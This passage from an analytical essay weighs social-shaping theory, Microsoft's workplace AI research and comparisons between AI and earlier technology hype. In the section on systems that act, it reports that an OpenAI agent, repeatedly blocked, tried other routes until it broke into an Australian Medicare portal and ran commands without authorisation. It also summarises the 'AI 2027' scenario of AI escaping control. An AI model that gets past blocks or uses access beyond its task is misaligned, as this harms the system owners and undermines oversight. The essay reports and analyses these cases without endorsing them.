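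The best reply is that a technology can affect work without determining the outcome. Social shaping, Baym's own position, allows a technology's features to have effects, and the Copilot experiment shows that access to a tool can change work. A claim is determinist only if it implies that the tool would have the same effect everywhere, which is inconsistent with the second half of the title, "uneven benefits". But the word "driving" still leaves out the people who make decisions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an executive set the target, the firm paid for unlimited use, and automated reviewers replaced human ones. "Employers are changing work with AI" would have been more accurate.

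Microsoft Research's article includes the sentence "Adoption primarily depends on model capability," which looks even more determinist. But the sentence directly follows a list of myths about software engineering and was probably meant to be the third myth in that list. Elsewhere in the article, Baym and her colleagues attribute decisions to use AI largely to workplace culture.

Microsoft's researchers have noticed that they repeatedly describe changes in work as revolutionary. On the podcast *Ideas*, with Butler and other colleagues, Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, reread her introductions to earlier reports. She had written in 2021 that work would never be the same again, in 2022 that it was changing faster than it had in a generation, and in 2023 that there had been two generational shifts. She concluded that these were all parts of one long change. But she also signed the April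 article, which describes this year's shift as "especially sharp".

Jenna Butler, another editor of the report, said in the same episode that introducing any technology to society is a "sociotechnical shift", meaning that the result depends partly on what people believe, how they use the technology and whether they will pay for it. She added that researchers had expected AI to benefit everyone but found that many factors affected who benefited. This is close to Baym's theory, but Baym did not take part in the episode.

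### Microsoft's interest

Microsoft sells AI for work and publishes research on whether it is useful. Butler and colleagues state that the 2025 report represents researchers' perspectives and not the company's views, but Teevan's introduction links it to Microsoft's mission. The Copilot experiment has closer commercial ties. Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of its four authors worked for Microsoft, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment makes the comparison between workers fair no matter who paid for the study, but the firms may not be typical, since all of them wanted to try Copilot early.

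In the researchers' defence, they have published much that does not help to sell Copilot. They reported that Copilot left meetings unchanged, and publicised workslop, the penalties for using AI and the losses among young workers. They also warned employers that monitoring staff through software often increases stress and erodes trust. Working at Microsoft gave them access to usage records that outsiders rarely see. Baym told Microsoft Research in 2018 that she hoped her work would help technology companies think in more sophisticated ways about how people adopt their products, and findings like these could do that.

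Outside research also gives some support to this mixed picture, though it is not fully independent of Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues, who work at universities, used Microsoft's internal data. Hao He and colleagues were university researchers and an independent researcher when they did their study, and the company they studied took no part in the analysis, but Hao He has since joined Microsoft. Both groups found large gains in coding along with bottlenecks or extra work at later stages, which makes it less likely that Microsoft's researchers invented the pattern.

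The company's interest is more likely to affect which remedies its researchers consider. They recommend training for workslop, and clearer communication and more flexible products for reluctant staff. The April article warns that AI which misunderstands a person's goals can be worse than no AI, but it mainly suggests better ways to design and use AI. It also says that organisations treating AI as a "collaborative partner" benefit most, but names no study that compares them with others. That claim suits a company selling AI assistants and needs better evidence than the article gives.

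## Does the comparison with earlier technology hype hold for AI?

Sceptics about AI often compare what people say about it with what people once said about the telegraph, the telephone or the internet. Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies met with extreme hopes and fears.
2. Those predictions misjudged what the technologies went on to do.
3. People talk about AI in the same way.
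4. Predictions about AI therefore deserve the same doubt.

Baym has not published this argument about AI, and it goes further than her work on older media, in which she warns against dismissing worries like Nick Carr's. Widder and Hicks come closer to it in their 2024 essay *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*. They argue that companies call AI inevitable to secure a place for it, as the promoters of railways, electricity and computers did before them. They conclude that generative AI represents "the ebb and flow of waves past."

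### Were the earlier predictions wrong?

The first step is well supported, at least for communication technologies in America, but the second is much weaker. The Atlantic cable did not bring peace, and teenagers going online did not bring a wave of sexual crime. But in the 1990s enthusiasts also expected people to shop, bank and look for partners online, all of which is now ordinary. Some of the fears also came true. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues connect the crisis in local newspapers with the ease of distributing information digitally. They also say it was reasonable to worry that print and television would spread misinformation, and note that new technologies displaced whole categories of workers, such as typists and the human "computers" who did calculations by hand.

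Widder and Hicks's own examples of railways, electricity and computers also count against the second step, because all three became dominant. Widder and Hicks may be right that none of them was inevitable, but anyone who had dismissed these technologies because their promoters exaggerated would have badly misjudged their importance.

Some sceptical predictions about AI have already failed. Widder and Hicks quote Goldman Sachs's head of equity research, who said that AI would have to solve complex problems to justify its cost, "which it isn't designed to do." In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991. The historical record therefore supports only the claim that people are bad at predicting the size, timing and form of a technology's effects, which is a reason to doubt confident dismissals as well as confident promises.

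### How people talked about ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence for the third step comes from Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became the object of hype between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, using archived copies to see how the companies had changed them. He also read 86 *New York Times* articles and statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, from chief executives such as Sam Altman to researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. He interpreted recurring metaphors and stories in this material but did not count them.

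Bareis identifies four elements of the hype. First, companies presented systems that predict likely words as if they were sources of knowledge, which he calls strategic ignorance. ChatGPT's landing page, for example, invited users to "Ask me anything!" Second, journalists and users focused on chatbots' eerie behavior, as when a reporter published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing urged him to leave his wife. Third, the press presented competition between companies as a battle. Fourth, prominent people spoke of AI as either salvation or apocalypse, most visibly in two open letters of 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other warning of human extinction. These elements reinforced one another as executives and researchers made claims, newspapers spread them, and politicians repeated them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction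 warning in a speech in September 2023.

Some of his findings complicate the idea that companies manufactured the excitement. The *Times* used the battle metaphor more than the executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. Three of the six chatbots had sober landing pages.

The study supports the third step, since talk about ChatGPT clearly swung between hope and fear. But Bareis did not analyse any earlier technology in the same way, and AI differs from the telephone in at least one respect. The telephone fears Baym describes came mainly from onlookers, whereas some of the people most alarmed about AI helped to build it. Bareis treats their warnings as a way of attracting attention, but these people might also know something that onlookers do not, and some of them, like Bengio, do not sell a chatbot.

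A further problem is that Bareis defines hype as promoting a future that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Critics must therefore show that a claim is implausible before calling it hype, which they cannot do by analysing rhetoric. Bareis even advises against criticising hype on grounds of plausibility, because any engagement brings it more attention. People who took this advice would have no way to tell an exaggerated claim from a true one.

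### Does familiar rhetoric make a claim less likely?

The fourth step does not follow from the other three, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 out of every 200 new technologies do grave harm, and that 90 percent of technologies provoke alarm whether they are harmful or not. Then 9 of the harmful technologies and 171 of the harmless ones provoke alarm. Of these 180 technologies, 5 percent are harmful, the same proportion as among all 200, so the alarm is not evidence of either danger or safety.

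Now suppose that researchers test one of these technologies and get a result that is four times as common among harmful technologies as among harmless ones. The odds that it is harmful rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 percent. The estimate changed because of evidence about the technology, not because of the public's reaction. Likewise, if promoters promise a revolution every time, their promises are not evidence for or against one.

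### Is a chatbot a medium?

The comparison also assumes that AI is the same kind of thing as a telephone. Baym's seven concepts for describing media can help check this. The following example illustrates her method but does not report her view. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a job application letter.

| Concept | Where it fits | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | She can ask for changes and get a new draft | The exchange reads like a conversation, but only one person is taking part |
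| Temporal structure | Answers arrive within seconds, as in live chat | She does not have to fit in with anyone else's schedule |
| Social cues | The text has a tone but no face or voice | A warm tone reveals nothing about a sender's feelings |
| Storage | The company may keep the conversation | Little strain |
| Replicability | She can copy the letter exactly | The same request may produce a different letter next time |
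| Reach | Millions of people can use the same chatbot | They all get different texts, so no single message has a mass audience |
| Mobility | She can use it on her phone | Little strain |

Baym's concepts of storage and mobility apply easily to chatbots and raise the same questions as they did for earlier technologies. If a job applicant tells a chatbot why she left her last job, that explanation may stay on a company's servers. Interactivity is harder to apply because using a chatbot is technical interaction in Baym's terms, but it can feel social, since the applicant is communicating with the chatbot as well as through it.

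Farrell and colleagues offer a way to preserve the older picture. Using the same example, they argue that the applicant is in "a technically mediated relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants", whose letters helped to train the system. On this account, the chatbot still connects people, much as a library does. But the earlier applicants cannot answer her and do not know she exists. The account fits a routine letter, which resembles thousands of others, better than it fits an answer nobody had written before.

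The seven concepts also don't cover whether the letter is good or its claims are true. If the woman lets the system send applications for her, she needs to know which accounts it can use and how to stop it, questions that don't arise with a telephone.

### Systems that act and discover

The comparison is weakest where AI systems act and make discoveries themselves. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues argued that large models are no more intelligent agents than library catalogues are. They accepted that other AI systems might one day become agents, but thought all such systems were still very far from human abilities. Two events in 2026 make that position harder to hold.

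In June an OpenAI agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps, broke into an Australian government website. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent met repeated blocks, tried other routes and entered a portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from official documents, adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On the Medicare portal, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The harm was slight. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, the acting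 prime minister, said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Still, nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told the agent to break in, whereas a person who misuses a telephone has decided to do so.

The other event was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which says, roughly, that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), Yang Liang writes that Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991 and that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, using a new differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case of that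 conjecture until 2025. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and the next day completed a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A library catalogue can only lead a reader to a proof that some book already contains. Farrell and colleagues did, however, expect large models to help scientists find "unprecedented connections". The proof is harder to reconcile with Bareis's technical argument. He names logic as an area where language models have problems because nobody designed them for it.

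### People behind the machine

Defenders of the comparison can give a sociotechnical reply, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as a single system. Baym has not made this reply about either event, though it fits her general approach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff chose the task and ran an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It waited until 10 September to email an Australian address for public tips, where officials took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Tighter permissions might have prevented the breach, and better monitoring would have shortened the delay.

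People also direct the mathematical work that AI does. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof about equations for the motion of fluids. OpenAI's researchers chose to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, after hearing rumours that two had been solved. They ran about 10,000 agents, which cost millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on closely related questions, publicly asked whether the company had taken its direction from his research.

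People also have to make sense of the results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that another of the company's proofs spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced its crucial idea with little emphasis. He wrote that the Lean version "doesn't give me any understanding."

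This reply accounts well for responsibility, since OpenAI cannot blame the agent for a breach that OpenAI's own decisions made possible. But it does not restore the comparison with the telephone. If the same staff had given a much weaker model the same task and permissions, it would probably have failed at the first few blocks. The model's ability was therefore one of the causes, along with the staff's decisions. Social shaping allows for this, but it then requires studying the model's abilities directly. Choosing to run a system is also different from choosing what it does, and OpenAI's staff had to find one bad run among billions.

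The reply is even weaker in mathematics. Text messaging spread in America when phone companies changed their prices, whereas no one's decisions affect whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians will decide how to use the new theorem, but it would be true even if none of them ever understood the proof.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Researchers disagree about how far and how fast such abilities will change society. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who led the 2025 paper, describes two opposing positions in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter.

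"AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research. Each system helps build a better one, and within a few years the systems surpass human intelligence and begin to escape human control, perhaps by exploiting the rivalry between the United States and China. In the worst ending, machines spread through the solar system and keep only engineered, human-like creatures alongside them.

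In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and computers. They expect its effects to be large but slow, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Much of air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They argue that AI systems cannot improve themselves into superintelligence, because a better design does not remove bottlenecks outside the system. They also doubt that AI could outwit people through superhuman forecasting, since they think trained human teams with simple tools are already almost as accurate as possible.

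Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism and say that powerful technologies regularly have unpredictable social effects. Baym's view is similar, although she does not appear to have taken a side in the dispute.

Farrell rejects both positions and denies that his own lies between them. He adopts the statistician Cosma Shalizi's idea that the "Singularity", a transformation too fast and deep to predict, began with the industrial revolution. Markets and bureaucracies are vast, impersonal systems that process information and can crush individuals, and Farrell sees language models as a new system of this kind. He finds no comfort in comparing AI with the past, because the past was full of upheaval. The 2025 paper similarly says that treating AI as a cultural technology "increases rather than decreases" its potential impact.

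Farrell is not a neutral judge. He traces "AI 2027" to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the horror writer H.P. Lovecraft, though he admits that the paper mentions neither the Singularity nor Lovecraft's monsters. Even if the paper's ideas come from fiction, its predictions could still be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor use history better than the four-step argument does. They point to the slow adjustment of organisations, a mechanism that researchers can look for in AI, rather than relying on a resemblance between old and new rhetoric. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases looks like an example, but the company that He and colleagues studied relieved one such bottleneck with automated reviews. In mathematics, it took a day to get from a proof to a computer-checked version, with no customers or regulators to wait for.

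Whether the comparison holds depends mainly on whether AI systems can do and check most AI research themselves. If they can, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance. If progress instead depends on long experiments and scarce computing power, the feedback loop in "AI 2027", in which AI speeds up AI research, will run slowly.

### Catastrophic risk

History is least informative about the worst outcomes. Nobody would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone, so not finding one in the historical record is weak evidence that none is possible. Physicists worked out how destructive nuclear weapons would be from the energy that splitting atoms releases, not from whether people had once panicked about dynamite.

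Anyone arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk likewise has to base the argument on claims about the systems. They must show that some system could do enormous damage, that it would do so against its operators' wishes or at someone's direction, and that people would fail to stop it in time. Researchers can look for evidence on each point by testing what systems can do, observing how they behave when a rule conflicts with a goal, and measuring how often monitors miss misconduct.

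The Medicare breach is relevant to the last two points. An agent went beyond its task without any known instruction to do so, and its makers took up to two months to find out. But it was collecting spending figures and did little harm. The proof is relevant to ability, but in a field where a computer can check every step. Skill at mathematics may not carry over to deceiving people or taking control of power stations. Whether or not someone expects a catastrophe, they have to explain why human oversight would or would not keep up with dangerous abilities.

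History is a better guide to how societies respond. Farrell and colleagues point out that people developed libel law to deal with print, and deposit insurance with banks, through long effort and continual revision. That is a reason to expect safeguards against harms that people can survive and learn from, but not against irreversible ones.
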